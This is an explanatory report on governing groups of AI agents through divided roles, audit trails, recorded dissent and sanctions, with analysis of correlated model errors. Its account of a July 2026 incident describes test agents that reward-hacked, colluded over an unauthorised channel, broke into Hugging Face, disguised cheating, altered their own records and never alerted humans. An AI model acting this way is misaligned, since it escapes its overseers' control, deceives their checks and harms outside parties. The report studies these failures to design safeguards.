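# Checks and balances among AI agents: divided roles, audit trails, recorded dissent and sanctions

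## What checks and balances among AI agents are, and why they are proposed

Checks and balances among AI agents are rules that let one agent, or a human, inspect, delay, block or reverse what another agent does. The term comes from constitutional theory, where it describes branches of government that restrain one another. Interest in applying the idea to AI grew in 2025 and 2026, as companies began to run groups of agents as well as single chatbots, and researchers found that the rules connecting the agents affect what the group does.

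An *agent* here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Several agents whose actions affect one another make up a *multi-agent system*, even if nobody designed them as a group, as when two agents write to the same folder.

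Suppose one agent in a small firm drafts a payment to a supplier, another approves it, and a log records both steps. The firm is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. The *institution* is the set of rules around the payment: who may draft, who may approve, who can read the log, who decides when the two agents disagree, and what happens to an agent that pays without approval. A *check* is a power that one party holds over another's action. The approving agent has one because it can refuse the payment, and the finance manager has another because she can read the log and recall the money. The log provides a check only when someone with the power to act reads it.

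In this report, verbs such as "refuse" and "decide" describe what agents output and do, without implying that agents understand or intend anything. Reid and colleagues give the same caution about their own vocabulary.

### Aligning one model and governing a group

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and most of it works on one model at a time. Developers reward answers that people prefer, test the trained model for dangerous behaviour and monitor its written reasoning. But "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", as the Gradient Institute wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

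In the office example, this could happen if the drafting agent passes on an invoice from a supplier it cannot verify, relying on the approver to catch mistakes. The approver confirms the arithmetic and the purchase order but assumes the drafter checked the supplier. Each agent follows its instructions and would pass a test on its own, but the firm pays a fraudster because the rules assigned the supplier check to neither agent.

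The problem takes a different form in markets. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents divided up a market or reduced competition without being told to collude. Each agent pursued the goal it was given, and this harmed customers, whose interests were not in any agent's instructions.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments in which agents competed for shared resources, handed work down a chain or made decisions as a group. Collusion-like coordination, conformity, deference to authority and failures of assigned roles all appeared at a non-trivial rate, though nobody had instructed the agents to behave that way. Safeguards on individual agents alone could not prevent these problems.

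Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared single agents with organisations of agents on consulting tasks. They found that an organisation of individually aligned agents tends to make trade-offs that a single agent would not. The size of the difference depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave similar results, while Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed a much smaller gap in ethics. Models from other developers also showed a smaller gap, but they adhered less well to Anthropic's principles even when they worked alone, which makes that result less encouraging. Testing one agent still does not show how a group will behave.

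Developers have mostly tested agents individually. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation found almost no multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

Another difference is who can set the rules. A firm that runs every agent in its payment office can change any of them. Reid and colleagues point out that once the firm's agents deal with a supplier's agents on a shared platform, it depends on terms that both sides have agreed to, and that on the open internet there may be no common authority. Their consultations with industry in mid-2026 suggested that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. Agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

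### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a very hard set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of those agents joined the intrusion. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model.

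Many of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted route. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in the channel came from those 198. Within hours, the agents could produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would examine their methods. They therefore spent most of their collective effort making the cheating look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

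The agents built something close to an institution of their own in the channel. They divided the work, with one agent coordinating much of it and, while it was active, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments. They also developed conventions for claiming ownership of a shared resource, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, some of which worked. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the message as social engineering and the first agent dropped it. Another time, an agent announced a higher-stakes plan, allowed about forty seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Such a short deadline makes a veto a very weak check, and even the vetoes that worked served a group that was working together to cheat.

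No agent told a human what the others were doing. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered reporting it, and none of those agents tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, others that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns in the message channel, which they treated as the authority. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, so ignorance does not explain why they didn't report it. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

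The investigators also found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. These alterations were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI was slow to notice this. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had set up the main channel, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Escalation, which means passing a case to a human or a higher authority, failed inside the company as well as among the agents. An internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant.

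OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and named four patterns of misbehaviour behind it: reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended means), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. The first two are faults of a single model, so the problem did not arise only from the agents' interaction. The other two can only occur between agents, and they enabled the group to do things its members could not do alone. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group passed milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed alone. This is strong evidence that interaction between agents needs checks, but the incident is weak evidence that better rules would have restrained them. OpenAI had relied on isolation and had given the agents no duties toward one another, so the July incident did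 not test divided roles or a reporting channel.

### Where the idea comes from

Groups of software agents were governed by rules before language models existed. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began building "electronic institutions", programs that fixed which roles agents could take in a setting such as an auction, and which messages each role could send at each stage. Agents at the time chose from a short list of permitted moves, so the software could reject everything else. Language-model agents write free text and code, which makes such rules much harder to enforce.

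A second line of work concerns where very capable AI would come from. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that it would more likely arise from many coordinated, narrowly bounded services than from one all-purpose agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined what this would mean for safety. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent assembles a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

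There might be no clear moment when such a patchwork arrives, and there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that interact heavily. They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade and delegate, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The market layer begins by insulating agents from the open internet and real financial systems, with humans verifying outputs before they take effect outside the market.

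According to the paper, the layers give robust protection if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. That condition is hard to meet. Agents may be copies of one base model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage over human groups because it makes the agents easier to coordinate. But if the overseers are also copies, the layers may fail together. The paper presents its framework as preparation for a future network of agents. Seven months later, the insulation layer failed in the OpenAI incident.

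Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) put the idea in constitutional terms in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, writing that "power must check power". Alignment usually relies on human raters to correct a model's answers. They compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and societies of agents would need similar roles, some of them held by humans. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might assess whether an executive agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards.

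This essay reports no test of such an institution. Its courtroom comparison also leaves out the problem that one model could fill every role in an AI courtroom, whereas human judges and attorneys are different people with separate careers and loyalties.

More detailed proposals followed within the year. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) applies the separation of powers to economies of agents. It acknowledges that its design monitors individual agents and pairs of agents but cannot detect a larger cluster that is turning into a patchwork AGI. It also acknowledges that it does not model the competitive disadvantage of agents that bear the cost of safety certification. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) sets out seven design principles from the social sciences and treats them as hypotheses to be tested by placing matched populations of agents under different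 rules.

### Three positions

Writers on the subject disagree about how much institutions can do to keep AI agents safe. Pierucci and colleagues argue that institutions can provide safeguards that training cannot. A capable model may acquire goals its developers never intended, and may then treat safety instructions that conflict with those goals as non-binding. Even agents that behave well in isolation may come to collude through repeated dealings, which an audit of a single agent would not reveal. Pierucci and colleagues still call training crucial, but they argue that safety should come from outside the model, through monitoring, rewards and sanctions that make compliance the agent's best option whatever its goals are. One weakness of this argument is that a sanction works only if somebody detects the violation, and an agent able to deceive its trainers may also deceive its monitors.

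Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, takes the more moderate view that institutions complement training. In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Krier calls model alignment necessary but arguably insufficient, just as a company hopes its employees are honest but still uses auditors. Some developers will be careless or malicious, so firms will have to deal with agents whose training they cannot vouch for. Rules are also quicker to fix than models, since an operator can add a checker or tighten a permission without paying for another training run. Anthropic's results fit this position best, because the gap between the group and the single agent shrank with a better-tested model but did not disappear.

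Sceptics argue that institutions among AIs will fail because a sufficiently capable agent will persuade, deceive or recruit whatever monitors it, and the monitors, as AI systems themselves, may be poorly placed to resist. The July attack provides some evidence for this view. More than 90% of the 533 agents active in the channel during the attack joined in. Afterwards, Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part, to read the transcripts, and found that it would often adopt the perspective of the agent under review. Axios also reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable.

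Krier replies that the objection treats intelligence as if it could overcome any obstacle. Persuasion requires a channel, and a designer can limit that channel to a few fixed message types, use monitors that keep no memory of earlier exchanges, or draw the monitors from different models. Checking work is also generally easier than producing it. These measures are sensible, but they assume that the designed channel is the only one, and in July the agents created a channel of their own.

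Krier's remedy for the July case has a related difficulty. Krier proposes a verifier that accepts an answer only when the record of the agent's actions shows that the agent reached it by the intended route. The July agents believed they faced such a verifier, and they tried to falsify the record. By 13 July they had found no way to erase the past entries that worried them most. Expecting the check did not deter the agents from tampering, but the record partly resisted it, which suggests that a check's effectiveness depends heavily on how it is built.

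Designers have four main mechanisms. They can divide roles, information and powers so that no agent completes a consequential action alone. They can keep an audit trail, an ordered record of who did what and with what permission, in a form that exposes tampering. They can require a group to record its disagreements and pass them on with the decision. They can also attach consequences to violations, such as suspending an agent.

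## Dividing roles, information and powers between agents

Accountants have long divided sensitive work so that nobody both requests and approves a payment. This separation of duties makes fraud harder, since fraud then takes two people, and gives a second person the chance to notice mistakes. Designers of multi-agent systems have borrowed the practice. They often also limit each checker to the information its job requires and keep agents from writing the rules they work under. In the payment office described earlier, the approving agent would never draft payments or read the drafter's reasons for them, and neither agent could raise the sum above which the finance manager has to sign.

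### Separating the maker from the approver

Telling an agent to ask before it does anything dangerous may not give the same protection. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave that instruction to three models from different families and asked each to rule on 150 proposed actions, five times each. The models let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One treated the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation, while the other two demanded confirmation even for legitimate deletions. Repeated runs of the same model on the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable.

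Jing therefore moved the division into software around the model. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate rules on it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program with a file of 17 rules. It gives the same ruling on the same action whichever model proposed it and whatever the planner argues.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases, which included ordinary work, openly dangerous commands, disguised commands and attempts to alter a file after approval. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent ran commands directly and 7.7% under the full design. Part of that improvement came from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can touch, rather than from dividing roles. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded under the design.

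The gate's security depended on small details of the approval step. An early version approved a description of the action rather than the file itself, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. After Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the file and made it valid for only one use, the gate blocked all of them. Jing found these faults by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

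*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime, the software in which agents operate, with some of these divisions built in. An agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. Developers can add other divisions, such as having one agent build a program and another run it. After a first stage downloads the components, the builder assembles the program without internet access. The runner also has no internet access, and it can run the finished program but not change it. If the builder slipped something malicious into the program, it could not run the program itself, and the program could not send anything over the internet when the runner ran it.

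Separation of duties stops an employee from approving their own request, but an agent may be able to get around it by trading approvals with a peer, which people rarely do. Jing quotes an industry analysis that warns of this but does not test collusion between agents. The 7.7% figure therefore measures only how well the design restrains a single hostile agent.

### Giving each checker only the information it needs

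William Waites at the University of Southampton built a document-writing system that divides information as well as tasks. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes its seven agents, three of which do the main work. The Composer drafts a text from source documents and a task description. The Corroborator receives the draft and the same sources, and checks whether the sources support every factual claim. If it finds an unsupported claim, it marks the draft "fabricated" and returns it with an explanation.

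A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which sees the text and the task description but not the sources. The Critic scores it from 0 to 100 on how well it is argued and whether it does what the task asked. If the score is below the threshold, usually 85, the draft goes back to the Composer with the comments from both checkers, and the cycle repeats.

Waites withholds the sources from the Critic because a reader who knows that evidence exists may accept a claim even if the text doesn't make it convincing. Human referees in blind peer review work under similar rules but can break them, whereas the Critic has no function for opening source documents and so cannot read them, whatever its instructions say. It may still learn about the sources indirectly, because Waites's list of its functions includes one for opening feedback reports, and the Corroborator's reports cover what the sources do and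 do not support.

Waites ran 474 small writing and filing projects through the system in early 2026, and 327 finished successfully. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and marked 381 (52%) as fabricated. Waites interprets the nearly even split as a sign that the Corroborator could tell good drafts from bad ones. This is weak evidence, since a checker that guessed would also reject about half, and nobody compared the verdicts with those of human fact-checkers.

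The Corroborator tested whether the sources supported the text, so it could label a true claim "fabricated", and a claim copied faithfully from a mistaken source would pass. When the system was writing about its own memory features, the Corroborator rejected drafts in six projects in a row. One draft claimed "comprehensive provenance tracking", though the documentation described no links between a document and its earlier versions. Another presented a user's one-time instruction to the system as routine. Waites resolved the rejections by improving the documentation, without changing the software.

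For the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last, which Waites reports as a 79% gain in quality. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average. No outside reader judged the documents, and the improvement was measured by the same Critic that the Composer was revising to satisfy. The stopping rule probably inflates the gain as well. A project ends once its score reaches 85, so even scores that varied at random would tend to finish higher than they started.

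The most striking result comes from a task the Composer could not do honestly. It had to summarise the themes and ideas of a body of research using only a search transcript with titles, author names and snippets.

1. The Composer invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft.
2. It acknowledged the problem and asked for clarification. The Corroborator rejected this too, as there was no finished document to check.
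3. It produced an accurate list of the papers. The Corroborator accepted the list, but the Critic gave it 28 because the task had asked for a synthesis.
4. It refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. The Critic gave this 85.
5. It developed the refusal further, adding ways to prevent the problem, and scored 92.

Waites overstates the case in saying that nobody instructed the agents to behave this way and that no individual agent had an incentive to. The Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, and the Critic scored refusal higher than anything else the Composer tried. The agents also had access to documents about institutional theory, though Waites reports a similar progression in an earlier case without them. A more modest reading is that the Composer broke an instruction and a separate checker with access to the sources made it comply. That finding is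 still useful, because the instruction alone had failed.

Waites had no control group, so the results cannot show how much the division contributed. Every agent ran on a model from the Claude 4.5 family, and a person supervised the work throughout. The system also drafted the paper that evaluates it, under Waites's direction. To test the division, Waites proposes comparing the system with one in which a single agent has all the roles, and with one in which the Critic is told not to look at the sources but still can.

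*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports a controlled test of whether a reviewer does better without seeing how the work was made. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct.

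| What the reviewer saw | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation that produced the work | 27.1% |
| The original request and the finished work, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer clearly did better than a reviewer taking a second look in the same conversation, but its small lead over the other two could be due to chance. The first version of Song's paper claimed an advantage over all three. Song withdrew part of that claim after discovering that most of the findings recorded in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, which made it unclear where they came from. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses the data and also finds no significant gain over a single ordinary review. It describes a related experiment in which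 a second round of review raised false alarms by 62%.

On this evidence, hiding the history from a reviewer does little to help it find errors. A better argument for information barriers is that they can keep hostile material away from an agent with the power to act. Jing describes CaMeL, a design in which one model handles the user's instructions and another reads untrusted material such as web pages. If a web page contains a hidden command, the model that reads it has no authority to carry it out. This protection works even if neither model is a good reviewer.

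### Keeping agents from writing the rules that judge them

An approval step offers little protection if the agents it constrains can vote to abolish it. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that managed shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and distinguished three levels of rules. *Operational rules* govern daily actions, including who monitors whom and what penalties apply. *Collective-choice rules* govern how people make and change the operational rules. *Constitutional-choice rules* determine who may take part and how people make the collective-choice rules. Rules at the deeper levels are usually harder to change, which lets people rely on them.

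AgentCity, a design from April 2026, can be mapped onto these levels. It is meant for an economy in which agents with different owners work together on the open internet. Its rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers so that no single party can rewrite it.

| Level | In an irrigation association | In AgentCity | Who writes the rules in AgentCity |
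|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | When each farmer may take water | Tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents |
| Collective-choice | How the farmers vote on water turns | How agents propose and vote, and how software and humans review the results | Humans |
| Constitutional | Who belongs to the association | Who may join, and what the economy is for | Humans |

Agents take part in collective choice by debating and voting on how to divide up the work. But humans write the rules of that process, and the agents cannot change those rules or the formula that turns their past performance into a reputation score. That score affects what work they win and what they earn.

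#### How the branches work

The agents act as a legislature. A proposal to split a project into tasks needs at least five sponsors. The agents see performance data, take a straw poll and discuss the proposal for up to three rounds, speaking in random order. At least 60% of them must then vote. Each voter ranks all the options, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is chosen. Software checks that option against fixed limits on budgets, skills, separation of roles and the order of tasks. If it passes, a clerk agent fills in a contract template, and software confirms that every term matches what the agents approved.

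Agents then bid for the tasks and do the work, while software controls the steps that move money or change the shared record. Each agent must submit a fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates the result, so that later changes to the log can be detected. The software freezes an agent whose behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern, and it blocks outputs that break a constitutional rule. The software can also check simple results. For valuable tasks, several agents repeat the work, and disputed results go to humans.

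Humans act as the judges, and a panel of at least five can freeze or release agents, order sanctions against their owners and amend the constitution. The agents can stop a task by declining to approve it, and the software can stop a task that the agents approved, but neither can veto the panel. In practice, this is closer to a hierarchy with humans at the top than to the separation of powers that AgentCity describes.

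#### The planned experiments

AgentCity's designers planned two simulations and registered their predictions in advance. In the main one, 200 agents share a pool of resources and work through 250 tasks over 200 rounds. Sixty per cent of the agents have cooperative instructions, 25% self-interested ones and 15% hostile ones. The designers compare four arrangements, with ten runs of each:

- no rules
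- rules written only into the agents' prompts
- legislation and execution enforced by smart contracts
- the full system, with financial incentives and adjudication added

Halfway through, they add ten agents that avoid work and five that vote as a bloc, remove 20 agents with high reputations, and declare one finished stage of the project a failure. They predict that the full system will complete more than 80% of the project's ten stages, and agents without rules fewer than 40%. The second simulation compares the full system to agents without rules, at sizes from 50 to 1,000 agents.

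The April paper reports no results from the full simulations, which were still running. Pilot runs with five agents showed only that the game creates a real conflict between individual and shared interests, and that there are measurable differences between the arrangements. The design limits what the full results can show. The last arrangement adds both financial incentives and adjudication, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Fixed decision rules replace the human judges, and will be more consistent than real people. The five colluding agents submit identical rankings, which the designers acknowledge is the easiest form of collusion to detect.

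#### Which rules to put out of reach

In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), Ali Ghoroghi, an engineer at Cardiff University, adapts a criterion that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed in 1962 to decide which rules should be hard to change. In his version, a rule belongs at the constitutional level when the worst harm from letting those present change it is greater than the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The people most at risk, such as a building's future tenants, are usually absent.

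This test supports the division that AgentCity's designers chose. If agents voted to make the reputation formula more lenient, the harm would fall on owners and customers who had no vote. A badly chosen task deadline does less damage, and the agents need to be able to fix it quickly.

Ostrom's findings also give a reason to let agents help write the rules. In the successful communities summarized in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, most of the people affected by a rule could help to change it. This protected their interests, a reason that applies mainly to the humans the agents work for. It also drew on their knowledge of local conditions, which can apply to agents because they may have more information than their owners about how a task should be divided. AgentCity's split follows this distinction fairly well, since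 agents write the rules where their knowledge of the work matters most.

McGinnis (2020) observes in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* that people who lose an argument at one level often try to move it to another. An agent that kept losing votes in AgentCity could not rewrite the voting procedure, but it could still try to persuade the humans who can. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for company software, guards against this by requiring two different people for any change to the rules used to evaluate an agent, so an attacker would have to compromise both.

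### Delay, expense and gaps

Dividing work between agents adds expense and errors even when every part functions. Jing's full design wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. In Waites's system, model fees came to only $0.29 per finished project, but that excludes planning and development. Waites puts a more realistic total for all the projects at about $500, compared with $149 for the core work. Checkers also produce false alarms. Song's fresh-session reviewer reported an average of 4.5 problems per document, and about two-thirds of them did not match any planted error. Each reported problem has to be reviewed, and if a person does this, their attention soon limits how much work the system can complete.

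AgentCity would be more expensive to run. Under its default settings, the central fund would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out nearly $99,000, so humans would have to adjust the fees or the payments. Its designers expect governance to delay more than 8% of rounds at the start and less than 3% by the end, but they have not yet tested either figure.

Refusing an action can also do harm. Ghoroghi considers agents that control heating and electricity in buildings, where blocking a command may leave a room getting colder. A checker there needs a safe default to switch to when it refuses a command. It also needs to consider requests together, because each approved command uses some of the capacity of a shared power line, and handling requests one at a time encourages agents to race for what remains.

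Gaps between roles are harder to see than delays. In the payment office, the drafter and the approver each did their own job, but neither checked the supplier. Waites's system has a similar gap, because the Corroborator compares the draft with the sources but no agent has the job of checking whether the sources are right. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, which calls its design the AAM/5C Model, describes a version of this problem that an agent could exploit. If the agent under review supplies the facts the checker relies on, it can get a false verdict even when the checker works perfectly. The remedy is for the checker to collect the important facts itself or get them from someone other than that agent.

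Dividing roles also assumes that the parties are separate. AgentCity gives each agent one vote, so an owner with ten agents has ten votes. It guards against this mainly with a deposit for each agent and a statistical test for suspiciously similar rankings. Counting votes by owner would address the problem more directly, as long as owners could not use one another as fronts. Even agents with different owners may run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

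### Who checks the final checker

Adding a checker creates a new party that might be careless, mistaken or corrupt. Ostrom describes this problem among people who share a resource. Catching rule-breakers burdens whoever does it, while everyone benefits, so each person would rather leave the job to others. Rewards could encourage people to enforce the rules, but somebody has to provide them, and each person would rather leave that to others too. Ostrom also criticizes theories that rely on an outside enforcer, because they often don't explain why the enforcer would do its job.

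Many real communities solved this problem partly by making monitors accountable to the people who used the resource. That solution is a poor fit for AI agents. Fishers want a monitor who protects the fish, but agents rewarded for finishing tasks may do better under a lenient monitor. In the July incident, the few agents that used the shared channel to raise concerns about the attack were appealing to the group carrying it out. A monitor of agents should therefore answer to the people the agents work for.

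Making the last checker simple enough for people to test can shorten the chain of checkers. Jing's system, including the gate, has 1,635 lines of code, and the agent has no permission to change the gate or its rules. An engineer can read a program of that length and attack it repeatedly, as Jing did. But a program like this can judge only what its rules describe. It can recognise an attempt to delete a protected file, but a model or a person still has to judge whether a literature review misrepresents its sources.

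AgentCity relies on a panel of people and tries to make them hard to corrupt. No member can be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row, and members cannot judge cases that involve their own agents. Members also put down equal deposits that add up to the project's value. The designers assume that an attacker would have to win over more than two-thirds of the panel and compensate each of those members for a lost deposit. Bribing four members of a five-person panel would therefore cost at least 80% of the project's value, and bribing five members of a seven-person panel would cost at least about 71%.

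This calculation is flawed because taking away a member's deposit requires a two-thirds vote of the panel, and a panel with two-thirds of its members bribed would not pass one. The members would then have little to lose, so the bribe could be much smaller. The designers also mention a watchdog mechanism, but that would need someone to check it too. They acknowledge that the system would have no defence left if the panel were compromised and most agents were hostile.

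The designers also assume that AgentCity's clerk agents are honest. Clerks enrol members, run the debates, supply the evidence and turn approved proposals into contracts. A dishonest clerk could therefore influence what the other agents see before they vote, and the panel could act against it only if someone noticed.

Ghoroghi accepts that the last checker will be fallible and treats it as "an institution to be governed, not a bedrock to be assumed". Ghoroghi's proposal relies on a computer model of the building, which may have faulty sensors or mistaken assumptions. The model should therefore state how uncertain it is, give reasons for its refusals and let people appeal against them, and somebody independent should audit it. Ghoroghi argues that an imperfect check is still better than none, just as an imperfect court is better than no court. That is a fair defence as long as people remember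 that the check is imperfect, because an approval that nobody questions can make a bad decision look safer than it is.

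## When a second agent adds little: shared errors and collusion

A second checker helps only when it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose the approving agent in the payment office misses one fraudulent invoice in ten, and the firm adds another approver with the same miss rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one fraud in a hundred gets past both. If both run on the same model and tend to miss the same invoices, the figure may be closer to one in ten, and the firm gains little from paying for the second approver.

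Separate agents can also fail together by colluding, that is, by cooperating against the interests of those they serve or are meant to check. An approver might recognize a fraudulent invoice and pass it anyway to protect the agent that drafted it. Keeping agents from communicating makes collusion harder but doesn't prevent shared errors, which occur even among agents that have no contact.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

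Call p the chance that a checker misses a fault, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the correlation between two checkers' misses. ρ is 0 if one checker's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. For two checkers with the same miss rate, the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the probability for independent checkers, and the second is the increase due to their similarity. With p = 0.1, both miss 1% of faults when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second checker misses a fault that the first has missed, which is p + ρ(1 − p). When ρ is 0.5, this chance is 55%, so an approver that catches 90% of frauds overall would catch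 only 45% of those the first checker missed.

For larger panels, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts n similar checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten checkers at ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many the firm adds, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, or 2 here. This formula suits panels that vote or average their scores. Where any single checker can block an action, the chance that all of them miss a fault also depends on how errors cluster across the whole panel, which pairwise correlations don't determine.

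The usual argument for panels comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. It applies when an odd number of people vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each has the same chance of being right, above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 90% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

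Independence here means that someone who knows the correct answer cannot predict one voter's choice any better by learning another's. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, which is good reason to doubt that they meet this condition.

### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to pick the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

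Accurate models often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for this. It takes the probability that two models choose the same answer, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the result by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, which is a problem for oversight because developers will want to use their most capable models as overseers.

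In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones.

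The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Removing one judge made the panel more accurate in six of nine cases.

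Some of these errors are debatable, since people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Human answers also overlap, but Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between four and six independent ones, depending on the dataset, or about twice what the models achieved. The panel's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ, though Goel and colleagues report a trend towards more overlap.

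A majority vote can discard correct answers when models make the same mistakes. For 98.4% of the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the correct answer. A majority vote got 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A firm can rely on the best model instead, but it first needs questions with known answers to identify it.

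Shared errors also weaken appeals. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked them at random, the share would have been well under 1%. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches whom any sensible screener would reject. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a worse chance with the next model than if the two made independent errors.

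### Judges that favour answers like their own

A checker is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

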